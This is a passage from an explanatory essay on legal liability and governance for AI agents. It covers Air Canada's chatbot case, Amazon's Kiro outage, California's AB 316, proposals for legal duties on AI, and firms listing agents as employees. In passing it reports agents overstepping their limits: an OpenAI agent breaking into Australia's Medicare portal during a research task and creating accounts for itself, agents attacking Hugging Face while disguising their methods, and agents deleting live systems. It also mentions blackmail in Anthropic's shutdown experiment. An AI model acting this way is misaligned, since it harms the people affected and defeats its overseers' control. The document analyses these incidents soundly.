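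The agent's task was to research public spending on health. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, so the special conditions of a hacking test cannot explain what it did.

OpenAI had a record of the intrusion by 12 August and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. Officials saw the message the next day, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company therefore took up to 55 days to notice what its agent had done, and at least another 29 to tell the people affected. The email went to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Nine days before the email, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not mention the intrusion, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which cites Guardian Australia.

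When the government made the intrusion public in late September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI and raised his concerns with Altman. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October and described new safeguards. Kwon accepted that OpenAI should have notified those affected much earlier. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted its first responses "fell short".

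A committee member asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write the notification email. Kwon said he didn't think so. Guardian Australia later learned that staff had used AI for some of the wording, then checked the text and sent it themselves. The committee held the company accountable for the email, as it did for the intrusion, regardless of which words AI had generated.

OpenAI explained and apologised, but it is not expected to face a penalty. Australia's federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the agent had not broken any current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

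In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the intrusion, including mandatory safety standards, a regulator that can penalise companies and test their models, and deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report, and that the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

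The review also proposed a new criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, it would apply when a model engages in harmful activity and the company that developed it did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Because the company would be the one committing the offence, a court would need to decide only what the company knew and did beforehand, not what the agent wanted. In OpenAI's case, a court could have asked about the three weeks before the Medicare intrusion, since one of the company's own teams had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May.

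## Air Canada and Amazon on who answers for an AI system

A company whose AI system causes harm can try to blame the system or the people who used it. Air Canada came close to blaming the system in a dispute over a refund of about 880 Canadian dollars. Amazon blamed a user when one of its cloud services failed in December 2025. Each explanation suited the company that gave it, though Air Canada's depends on the actor view and Amazon's on the tool view.

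### A refund for a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. But the reply linked to a page where Air Canada said it would not consider such requests after travel.

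Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline into February. An Air Canada employee then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (Two of his additions are $10 out, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been $670.88.)

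The description of the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" comes from Rivers's account of Air Canada's argument. He reported that the airline claimed it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. He wrote that this in effect made the chatbot responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission".

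Treating the chatbot as an employee would not have freed Air Canada from liability, because companies usually answer for what their staff tell customers at work. For its defence to work, the airline needed the chatbot to be independent of it, like a separate travel agency. Rivers took the tool view, holding that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page.

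He then applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada answered that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one page over the chatbot, or check one part of the website against another. The airline also cited its contract terms but did not produce them.

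The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. Air Canada, represented by an employee, gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

The decision also leaves open whether a company is liable if it tests a language model thoroughly and the model still gives a customer the wrong rule. Rivers wrote that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and by that standard the company would owe the refund. But he awarded damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that had taken such care might not owe it.

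### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells to software developers and uses itself. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had played a part in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

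Amazon disputed the report on its website and also sent statements to the press. The two accounts compare as follows:

| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A brief interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which tracks customers' cloud spending, in one region |
| What made the change | Kiro | Calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence |
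| Permissions | Kiro had the engineer's own permissions, and nobody else had to approve | A misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Cause | Engineers let an agent work without intervening | User error, "not AI" |
| Other incidents | A second outage, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer | Denies that a second event affected AWS |

Both sides accept that Cost Explorer failed, that an AI tool was involved and that someone had more access than intended. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, so that claim depends on anonymous sources.

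Amazon had a good reason to blame access settings. Narrower permissions would have prevented the interruption whatever Kiro tried to do, and an engineer can correct a permission more easily than a model's judgement. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not", nobody should have that much access without a colleague's review. The newspaper reported that the agent worked with its user's permissions, which NIST's staff also warn against.

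Amazon also had a commercial reason, because it sells Kiro. In its statement to The Decoder, Amazon stressed that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users must configure which actions it can take. Amazon bore the loss from the December interruption whichever explanation was right. But the same reasoning would leave a customer that had bought Kiro to bear the loss from a similar interruption.

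Amazon also claimed that the same issue could arise with any developer tool or manual change. This is true of the permissions, but a misconfigured role only makes a deletion possible, and a person or tool still has to choose that action. An engineer with the same access might have made a smaller repair. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its published statement included no figures that would let an outsider check this.

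"User error" also describes the human part too narrowly. The engineer who let Kiro work may not have set up the role, and individual engineers do not decide whether a company requires a second approval. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so its earlier procedure was presumably part of the problem.

A similar dispute followed in March, after four severe incidents in one week on Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. It said the cause was an engineer following inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

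That explanation includes at least three failures. Somebody left the wiki out of date, the agent presented old information as current, and the engineer acted on it. Yet Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon has also said publicly that the cause was "unrelated to AI", and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. The agent's advice was at least part of the cause by Amazon's own account. To prevent a repeat, Amazon needs to correct the wiki and the agent as well as train the engineer.

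### An investigator when it succeeds

Amazon's employees describe their agents differently when the agents work well. In August 2026 a developer on the Kiro team published *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), about an agent that diagnoses faults in live systems. The article calls the agent "the investigator". One Sunday an alarm went off at 2:33 a.m., and less than 14 minutes later the agent had ruled out the competing explanations and recommended what to do. The engineer on call read its findings and made the decision.

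The arrangement is sensible, since 96.9 per cent of the agent's tool calls only read information and the team can put controls on the rest. A developer's blog post is also not the company's legal position. Still, the contrast shows how easily a company can credit an agent with initiative when the agent finds a fault and call it a developer tool when it may have caused one. Researchers have found in experiments that such wording can change how people divide blame between an AI system and the humans behind it.

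Air Canada made the opposite argument, and it was just as selective. If the chatbot's answers had led Moffatt to buy a more expensive ticket, the airline would almost certainly have counted the extra fare as its own revenue, not the chatbot's. One way to test any such explanation is to ask whether the company would have described the system the same way if the system had made it money.

Moffatt's lawsuit gave the tribunal the chance to reject Air Canada's argument. Amazon's explanation faced no comparable test. Outsiders can sometimes question a company without suing, as an Australian parliamentary committee did with OpenAI over the Medicare intrusion, but most incidents are too small to get that attention.

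### The defence that California removed

California has since barred one of these explanations as a defence in civil lawsuits. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The ban was meant to close a possible gap in negligence law, which depends on what people did or failed to do. An analysis for the California Legislature gave the example of an AI system that misdiagnoses a patient, where the defendants might argue that they were not liable because the system acted independently. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". The plaintiff still has to prove every part of the case, so no one is automatically liable, and the defendant keeps its other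 defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or entities.

Suppose Rosa, who runs a bakery in Sacramento, keeps her invoices with a small online bookkeeping service. The service uses an agent, built on another company's model, to remove duplicate records. The agent mistakes five years of Rosa's invoices for duplicates and deletes them, and she pays $40,000 to have them reconstructed. She sues the service for negligence. Assuming the court allows such a claim for lost data, the service's possible arguments fare as follows:

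| The service argues that | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to delete the invoices by itself | Barred |
| Rosa had her own copies, so the deletion did not cause the cost | Open, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could reasonably have expected the agent to do this | Open, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The model's developer knew of the fault and kept quiet | Open, as evidence of another company's fault |
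| It tested the agent, limited its access and kept good backups | Open, because Rosa still has to prove carelessness |
| Her contract limits its liability to a year's fees | Probably open, as another defence |

The first and third arguments are hard to separate. A company that may not argue that its agent acted autonomously can still argue that the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable, and it would use much the same evidence. Courts will have to decide how far a company can use unforeseeability to revive the barred defence. Claims of unforeseeability should get weaker as incidents accumulate. A coding agent wiped PocketOS's live database and backups in April 2026, so a company could hardly call a mistaken deletion unforeseeable after that.

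Suppose the jury accepts that the developer shares the blame. It assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the service, 20 per cent to the developer and 10 per cent to Rosa, who had ignored advice to keep copies. Her award falls by her own share:

$40,000 × (1 − 0.10) = $36,000

If Rosa has sued both companies, California's general rules let her collect the whole $36,000 from either one, because her loss is financial, and the companies can then settle their shares between them. The agent has no share, even though "entity" could include an AI agent in ordinary English, as it does in Martin and Mercer's definition of an insider. If the service could assign half the fault to its own agent, it would regain the defence that the law removed.

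If Moffatt had sued in California, AB 316 would have barred the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. It would not affect an explanation like Amazon's, because "a user misconfigured the access settings" blames a person. That explanation may well be correct in a particular case. It would probably help Rosa, since the user who misconfigured the agent would be an employee of the service. It would hurt the service if the developer used it as a defense.

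### Electronic persons

A more radical way to fill a gap in liability is to make the machine itself liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. A legal person does not have to be human. A company is one, so it can own property, make contracts and be sued.

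In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected that the proposal overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that the comparison with companies failed, because a company has people who represent and direct it.

An electronic person may also lack the money to pay its victims. If a manufacturer set one up with a fund of €50,000 and the robot caused €2 million of damage, the victims would recover 2.5 per cent of their losses unless the law also let them sue the manufacturer. If they can sue the manufacturer, making the robot a person adds little. The 2017 resolution also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, either of which could pay victims without changing the robot's legal status.

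The European Union never adopted electronic personhood. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU has since revised its product liability rules to cover software, including AI, so that consumers can claim against a manufacturer for a defective product without proving negligence. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

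Some US states have ruled out personhood for AI in advance. A 2022 Idaho law denies it to AI, animals, objects and features of the environment. A 2024 Utah law forbids public bodies to grant or recognise it. In Ohio, House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and stop them from marrying, owning property or running companies. The bill lapses if the legislature does not pass it before the session ends in December 2026.

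A ban on AI personhood rules out the argument that an AI system should pay, but it does not settle which human or company should. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a new company with AI agents, gives them their first instructions and leaves them to work without human oversight. The agents are not legal persons, and it may be hard to hold the founder liable for their acts as an employer is liable for the acts of staff.

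The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, may not help much. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be legal agents, though it also notes a suggestion that the case for applying agency law grows with a system's autonomy. A court could still find the founder careless for leaving the agents alone. But if he had tested them well and supervised them reasonably, the victim of an unusual failure might be unable to sue anyone successfully.

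### Duties without rights

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose a status between tool and person. They would make an AI agent a "legal actor", which means that the law does two things:

1. It treats the agent's actions as the agent's own.
2. It imposes duties on the agent.

The agent would not acquire any rights. They argue that rights and duties can be held separately, since children have rights but fewer duties than adults. They acknowledge that the main historical example of duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model.

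They also propose that people design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws and refuse illegal orders. They mean future agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert. They worry most about governments, where legal immunities make it hard to sue officials or the state. If a minister orders a tax official to search the records of the minister's critics, the official may refuse, resign or talk to a newspaper, whereas an agent that only serves its principal would run the search.

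They answer the tool view with an analogy. After a stabbing, people blame the attacker, not the knife. But if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would seem reasonable to require it to. AI agents can increasingly do something comparable, because they can read a law and reason about whether an action would break it.

The analogy supports requiring knives of this kind to retract, but it is less clear that the duty has to belong to the knife. A law could instead require manufacturers to sell only retracting knives, much as safety rules for other products do.

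O'Keefe (2025) writes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that telling AI to follow the law is at present a bit like telling cows to follow it, because no law applies to either. One solution is to use a legal fiction and treat an agent as having broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. A 2025 Rhode Island bill took this approach. It would have made developers of certain models strictly liable for some harms to third parties when a model's conduct would count as a crime, an intentional wrong or negligence if an adult of sound mind had done it.

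O'Keefe prefers real duties, mainly because the fiction is hard to apply when agents do things no human could, such as copy themselves, erase their own memory or deal with hundreds of people at once. If 20 copies of an expenses agent each approve a payment within their own limit but together exceed the company's limit, it is unclear what a human "doing the same thing" would have done. A court would have to decide whether the copies were one actor or 20. Legislators may also want rules that apply only to AI, which no human could break.

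His other argument concerns payment. An employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee has committed a wrong, so applying that rule to AI requires a duty that the agent could breach. O'Keefe concedes that the fiction could work here too if the law were changed further.

Many laws also depend on a state of mind. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues reply that an intention may consist largely of a plan, or a disposition to act towards a goal, which an AI agent could have whether or not it has experiences. Courts already infer people's intentions from what they do. This approach works fairly well for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which spent days planning how to disguise their methods. It helps little with Rosa's invoices, because the agent believed they were duplicates. For such mistakes, a court would need a standard of care for AI agents, and O'Keefe and colleagues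 acknowledge that an agent's negligence may be harder to determine than its intention.

### Whether a duty needs someone to punish

One objection is that a duty means little unless someone can be made to answer for breaking it. An AI agent has no savings to pay damages with, and prison would not punish it. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. defined a legal duty as a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for doing certain things. On that definition, an AI agent that cannot suffer or pay has no legal duties, even if a statute assigns it some.

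O'Keefe and colleagues rely on a different account, from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. He observed that people who accept a rule use it to guide and judge conduct, rather than merely calculating the consequences of breaking it. Most people, for example, pass a shop every day without working out their chances of getting away with theft. O'Keefe and colleagues need to show only that developers can build AI agents that behave as if they accepted rules in this sense, not that the agents actually accept them.

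They also point out that the law does not rely only on punishment to control companies, which cannot go to prison either. It grants charters only for lawful purposes, holds directors to a duty not to break the law deliberately, and can dissolve a company that keeps offending. Similar measures are possible for AI agents, and they don't depend on making the agent suffer. A regulator could require tests before an agent goes into government service and withdraw it if it later broke the law. A court could let a person out of a contract that an agent had obtained by deceit.

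But nearly all these measures act on people. If a court dissolves a company, its directors lose their positions and its shareholders lose money. The rules that O'Keefe and colleagues say a legislature might adopt all apply to people who develop, possess, deploy or use an AI agent. A court would then use the agent's duty as a standard for judging the product and the people responsible for it. The objection therefore shows that an agent's duty could not replace human liability, but O'Keefe and colleagues do not propose that. They make the narrower claim that such a duty could be useful, which the objection does not refute.

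How useful it is to require AI agents to follow the law depends on whether developers can build agents that obey. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that systems trained by deep learning are not code in the conventional sense, so their behaviour does not reduce to fixed rules. Experience so far supports that doubt. In Anthropic's experiment, a written rule made blackmail less common but did not stop it. OpenAI's agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and attacked it anyway. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents will not follow the law by default, and would require evidence that an agent complies before it gets a sensitive government job.

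A legal duty on the agent could also make it easier for a company to shift blame. Under AB 316, the bookkeeping service cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. If the agent had a legal duty of care, the service could try to present the agent's breach as the fault of another "entity". O'Keefe and colleagues say they do not want to deflect responsibility from developers and users. A legislature that adopted their proposal could prevent this by stating that an agent's breach never reduces the liability of the people behind it.

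The agent's duty would make a difference to Rosa mainly if the service were strictly liable when the agent breached it. She would then have to prove that the agent was careless, but not that the service was careless in testing or supervising it. That could save her an expensive argument about evidence that only the service holds, such as its test results and the agent's permissions. The same legislature could give her this advantage more directly by making the service strictly liable for records that its software wrongly deletes.

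She would still need a defendant who can pay. O'Keefe and colleagues say one reason not to rely on lawsuits after the event is that some companies cannot pay. If the bookkeeping service has one founder, a staff of AI agents and $3,000 in the bank, a $36,000 judgment will not recover her costs, whoever is legally at fault, but compulsory insurance would.

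## Lattice's plan to give AI systems employee records

A company can treat an AI system as a member of staff without claiming any legal status for it. In July 2024 Lattice, which sells HR software, announced that it would let customers give "digital workers" official employee records, but it withdrew the plan three days later. Other companies have since given AI agents logins, managers and places on the organisation chart, and researchers have tested whether this changes how carefully people check an agent's work.

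### Three days in July

In *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment of AI*, Lattice's chief executive, Sarah Franklin (2024), promised that digital workers would be trained and given goals, performance measures, access to systems and a manager, "just as any person would be". A screenshot showed a sales agent called Piper on an organisation chart. The plan did not include any rights, despite the headline of Rogelberg's *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan to give AI ‘workers’ rights* (2024).

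Critics objected mainly to the comparison with people. Sawyer Middeleer, who worked at an AI sales company, wrote that it "disrespects the humanity of your real employees", Rogelberg reports. Chris Nicol of the invoicing company Xelix could not decide whether the idea was "ridiculous and stupid or seriously dangerous", according to Raconteur's *Lattice CEO on ‘digital worker’ misunderstanding*. On 12 July Franklin wrote in a note added to the announcement that it had raised "questions that have no answers yet" and that Lattice would not pursue digital workers in its product.

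A month later she defended the idea in HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains ‘big misunderstanding’ over AI rollout* (2024), saying that Lattice had meant to show where a company used AI and to put a human in charge of each system. The agents would have had a separate type of record, in a different colour from the employees'. But her announcement had called AI agents "our colleagues", so Lattice was partly responsible for the misunderstanding. She later told Raconteur that the company had only "pressed pause" and that she did not think the announcement was a mistake.

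### Digital employees at BNY

The bank BNY went ahead with a similar arrangement. In 2025 its chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, described two kinds of AI worker, one that cleaned up code and one that validated payment instructions, according to Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails*. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reports that by October the bank had more than 100 digital employees with logins, email addresses, human managers and performance reviews. A later account by Microsoft, which sells AI products, puts the total at nearly 140 and mentions that they have avatars and employee numbers.

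The logins let the agents work in the bank's systems without using an employee's account. Each copy of an agent works within a narrowly defined team to limit the information it can access, which is least privilege described in personnel terms. The bank planned the email accounts so that agents could contact colleagues about problems, but if a mailbox accepts messages from outside, strangers could also send the agent hidden instructions.

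The bank's chief executive, Robin Vince, said the manager of an agent nicknamed Payment Pete is responsible for training it and making sure it does the right things, "like a performance review, if you will". His comment, quoted in InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, suggests that the review is a check on the agent's work rather than an ordinary appraisal. The bank's digital employees also do not correspond one for one to lost jobs. Its finance chief said the slightly smaller workforce was "not really anything to do with AI yet", according to NASCUS's *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (2026).

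Other organisations have taken a similar approach to BNY's. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,261 managers in personnel and finance, 23 per cent of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. An executive at a logistics company told the researchers that its agent had a job description and performance targets, "just like anyone else". The researchers recruited managers through a commercial network of experts, so the 23 per cent may not hold for companies in general.

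### From hiring to dismissal

Employers manage staff both by controlling what people can do and by influencing what they want to do. The methods of control usually have an equivalent for an AI agent, but the methods of influence seldom do.

| Step | What it achieves with a person | Nearest act with an AI agent | Does the security purpose survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Screens out people with a worrying history | Choosing a model and testing it with its prompt and tools | Partly, because tests say little about unfamiliar situations |
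| Onboarding | Grants access, teaches the rules and secures a promise of confidentiality | Granting access and writing the rules into the prompt | Yes for access, no for the promise |
| Supervision | Catches mistakes and gives the employee someone to ask | Checking logs and approving important actions | Yes, if the checks match the agent's speed |
| Appraisal | Measures the work and rewards improvement | Measuring the error rate | Yes as measurement, no as a reward |
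| Discipline | Corrects one employee and warns the others | Editing the prompt, retraining the model or narrowing permissions | Yes as repair, no as a warning |
| Dismissal | Ends access, and the prospect of it deters misconduct | Revoking the agent's credentials | Yes for access, but it deters only people |

Franklin told HR Brew that personnel departments already know how to bring "unknown entities" into a company and get their agreement to keep information confidential. The retailer can enforce such an agreement with Dana, its clerk, by suing her if she breaks it. An agent can't make an enforceable promise, so the retailer needs one from the company that supplies the model, covering what that company stores and who can read it. A personnel department that put the agent through the usual induction could overlook the need for this contract.

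Goals also work differently for an agent. If Dana's record sets a target of closing 80 refund claims a day, she has a reason to meet it because her pay or promotion may depend on it. The same target in an agent's record has no effect until somebody adds it to the prompt. The agent might then put too much weight on it and approve doubtful claims to reach 80, much as the agent in the six agencies' example switched off security updates to maximise uptime.

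A human supervisor can also fall behind quickly. Suppose the retailer's agent issues 1,000 refunds a day and gets 5 of them wrong. A supervisor who reads 20 at random each day will find a mistake about once every ten days, and by then the agent will have made about 50 mistakes. At the same error rate and 50 refunds a day, Dana would take 200 working days to make that many. The agent's supervisor therefore needs automatic checks on every refund.

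Appraising an agent is useful if it leads to a repair. A yearly meeting suits Dana, but the agent needs new tests after every change to its set-up. A poor result gives the agent no reason to improve. As one manager told Wiles and colleagues, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI". A warning to one clerk may make the others more careful, whereas correcting the refund agent's prompt doesn't change the expenses agent.

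Dismissal can be more complete for an agent than for a person. Dana will remember what she learned about customers after she leaves, but the retailer can delete the agent's stored notes. The retailer also has to find any copies, sub-agents, scheduled tasks and data held by the supplier. If the agent has created accounts for itself, as OpenAI's did, it may still have access through them.

The retailer should revoke the agent's credentials before anyone discusses replacing it in emails it can read. In Anthropic's experiment, the blackmail came after emails like these.

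### What calling AI an agent does to blame

The first good evidence on wording came from art. In 2018 a portrait made with a machine-learning program sold for $432,500 at Christie's, which had publicized it as the creation of an artificial intelligence. The money went to the art collective that had selected and printed the image, while a young programmer whose code the collective had apparently reused got nothing.

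*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports two online studies based on the case. The first had about 127 participants, judging by the reported statistics. Those who saw the AI system as more human-like assigned it more responsibility, with an average score of 4.75, compared with 3.03 for the rest. This was only a correlation, so the second study, with about 320 participants, varied how the system was described. One group read about a tool that an artist used, and the other read about an AI artist that acted independently.

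Describing the AI system as an agent led people to assign more responsibility to it and to the technologist who had created its learning algorithm, and less to the artist. If the two groups were about equal in size, each shift was roughly 0.3 to 0.4 of a standard deviation, which is fairly modest. The effect was somewhat larger when participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved. The artist's share fell by about 0.6 of a standard deviation and the technologist's rose by about 0.5.

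Human-like language reduced blame for the person using the system but increased it for the person who had built it, which complicates the common worry that such language excuses everyone involved. A company that buys an agent might therefore benefit from calling it an actor, while the company that sells it might do better to call it a tool, as Amazon did with Kiro. The two descriptions differed both in how independently the AI system behaved and in how human it sounded, so the study can't show which difference mattered. It also measured opinions about a painting and didn't test whether anyone had checked the AI system's work.

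### Checking the work of ALEX-3

Wiles and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 813 of the managers they had surveyed. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained deliberate errors. Personnel managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. The researchers randomly assigned managers to be told that the drafts came from an AI tool (261 managers), an AI employee called ALEX-3 (274) or a human employee called Alex (278). The documents were otherwise identical.

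Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. The researchers found an effect only among managers whose own organisations already listed AI agents on a chart. The estimates for that group are roughly as follows:

| | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for a second reviewer when a needless request carried a penalty | 50% | 72% |
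| Responsibility the manager accepted personally | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of her objections that were correct. It fell by about 16 per cent. The human label produced no similar drop, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the result. Wiles suggests that managers stop thinking of the work as their own. She told HCAMag, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that if you started calling your spreadsheet Steve, you might come to believe that Steve had made the mistake.

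The finding is plausible but less certain than its publicity implies. If the survey's 23 per cent also holds for the experiment, the group included about 190 managers, or about 60 for each label. Their companies were also larger on average and keener on AI than the rest, although the researchers found that neither company size, industry nor the managers' own use of AI could explain the pattern. The public part of the trial's registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), doesn't mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't confirm that the researchers chose this group before they saw the results.

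BCG, a consulting firm whose staff helped to run the study, summarised it in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026). The summary reports 18 per cent fewer errors found in a study of more than 1,200 managers. It does not mention that the effect appeared in only one group or that about a third of those managers were not in the experimental sample.

The requests for a second reviewer may also have been sensible. Wiles told HCAMag that managers were "kicking it down the road". But the experiment paid managers to ask for help if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and managers in this group had caught only 30 to 37 per cent on average, so asking was usually the right choice. Those who heard about an AI employee were about 17 percentage points more likely to make the choice that the rules rewarded than those who heard about a tool. They did worse reviews but were better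 at getting help when they needed it. In a real company, a colleague would have to do that extra work.

### Does working with AI reduce a person's blame?

Other experiments seem to contradict the shift of responsibility towards the machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people assigned more responsibility to a person teamed with an AI system than to a person teamed with another human. This held even when participants imagined themselves in that position and had a reason to avoid blame. The paper suggests that people see the human as the only member of the human-AI team with legitimate moral discretion.

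The two findings can both be true because they make different comparisons. Working with an AI system may leave a person with more responsibility than working with another person would, and calling the system an employee may then reduce that responsibility. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers who heard about an AI employee still assigned more responsibility to themselves than to the system.

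When an AI system can't pay, the responsibility people assign to it also has to be shifted to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to divide the fault for an incident, then to divide it again without the AI system. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors first gave 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 per cent to the company that deployed the system, 35 per cent to the user and 15 per cent to the system itself. If the company absorbs the system's 15 per cent, its share rises to 55 per cent. If 5 of those 15 points go to the victim instead, the victim recovers 85 per cent of the loss rather than 90. Calling an agent a colleague could therefore cost someone outside the company money, even where the law doesn't treat the agent as a party.

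### Morale and adoption

The experiments on blame don't address Middeleer's objection, which was about respect for staff. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager told Wiles's team a company should "put AI on the org chart" if it wants its people to feel easily replaced. In the survey, managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee were more worried about their job security and trusted their company's use of AI less, but they were also more optimistic about AI.

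Kropp, Bedard and colleagues have since written in a summary for BCG's research institute that a randomised experiment found humanising AI can erode professional identity and trust. In the March draft, however, the evidence on identity and trust comes from correlations in the survey. The experiment measured worry about job security, and the label had no detectable effect on it. Reading about ALEX-3 for a few minutes may not be enough to change how someone feels about a career, so the objection remains reasonable but largely untested.

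There is also little evidence that treating AI agents more like employees improves adoption. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, argues that it does, and that it makes the agents' contribution easier to understand. In the experiment, the label did not make managers keener to adopt AI. However, about 90 per cent of those who heard about a tool already wanted to adopt it, so there was little room for improvement.

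### An owner and a review date

The best argument for the analogy is that it gives companies a familiar way to manage agents. Fuller wants each agent to have a defined role, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation, with people still responsible for the risk. Managers already know how to do these things for staff. If a company lets pilot projects turn into daily work without reviewing the agents' permissions, assigning every agent a manager would be an improvement.

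Critics reply that the familiar words carry false assumptions. ISPR's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) argues that these words create unrealistic expectations of AI and leave the employees responsible for the AI worse off. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns, as Margaryan does, that human-like descriptions can hide the people responsible, but acknowledges that researchers still need controlled, long-term studies of how much those descriptions matter.

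Wiles wants every agent to be "owned by a person" who answers for what it does, which gives the agent a manager without treating it as an employee. Companies talk about equipment this way, and many already keep an asset register, a list of the hardware and software they own. An entry for the retailer's agent could hold the same details as an agent directory, plus a review date, the model version and the supplier's contract. A personnel file has no obvious place for the last two.

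An asset register can therefore do the same job in principle, but personnel systems work better in practice. When Dana's manager leaves, somebody has to approve her holidays, so the company soon notices that she has no manager. A laptop or an agent keeps working after its owner leaves, and that person may stay on the register for years. Staff also look at the organisation chart but rarely see the asset register, so listing agents on the chart makes it easier to find out which one handled a claim and whom to call about it. The retailer could get that benefit by publishing its list of agents, without giving them job titles.

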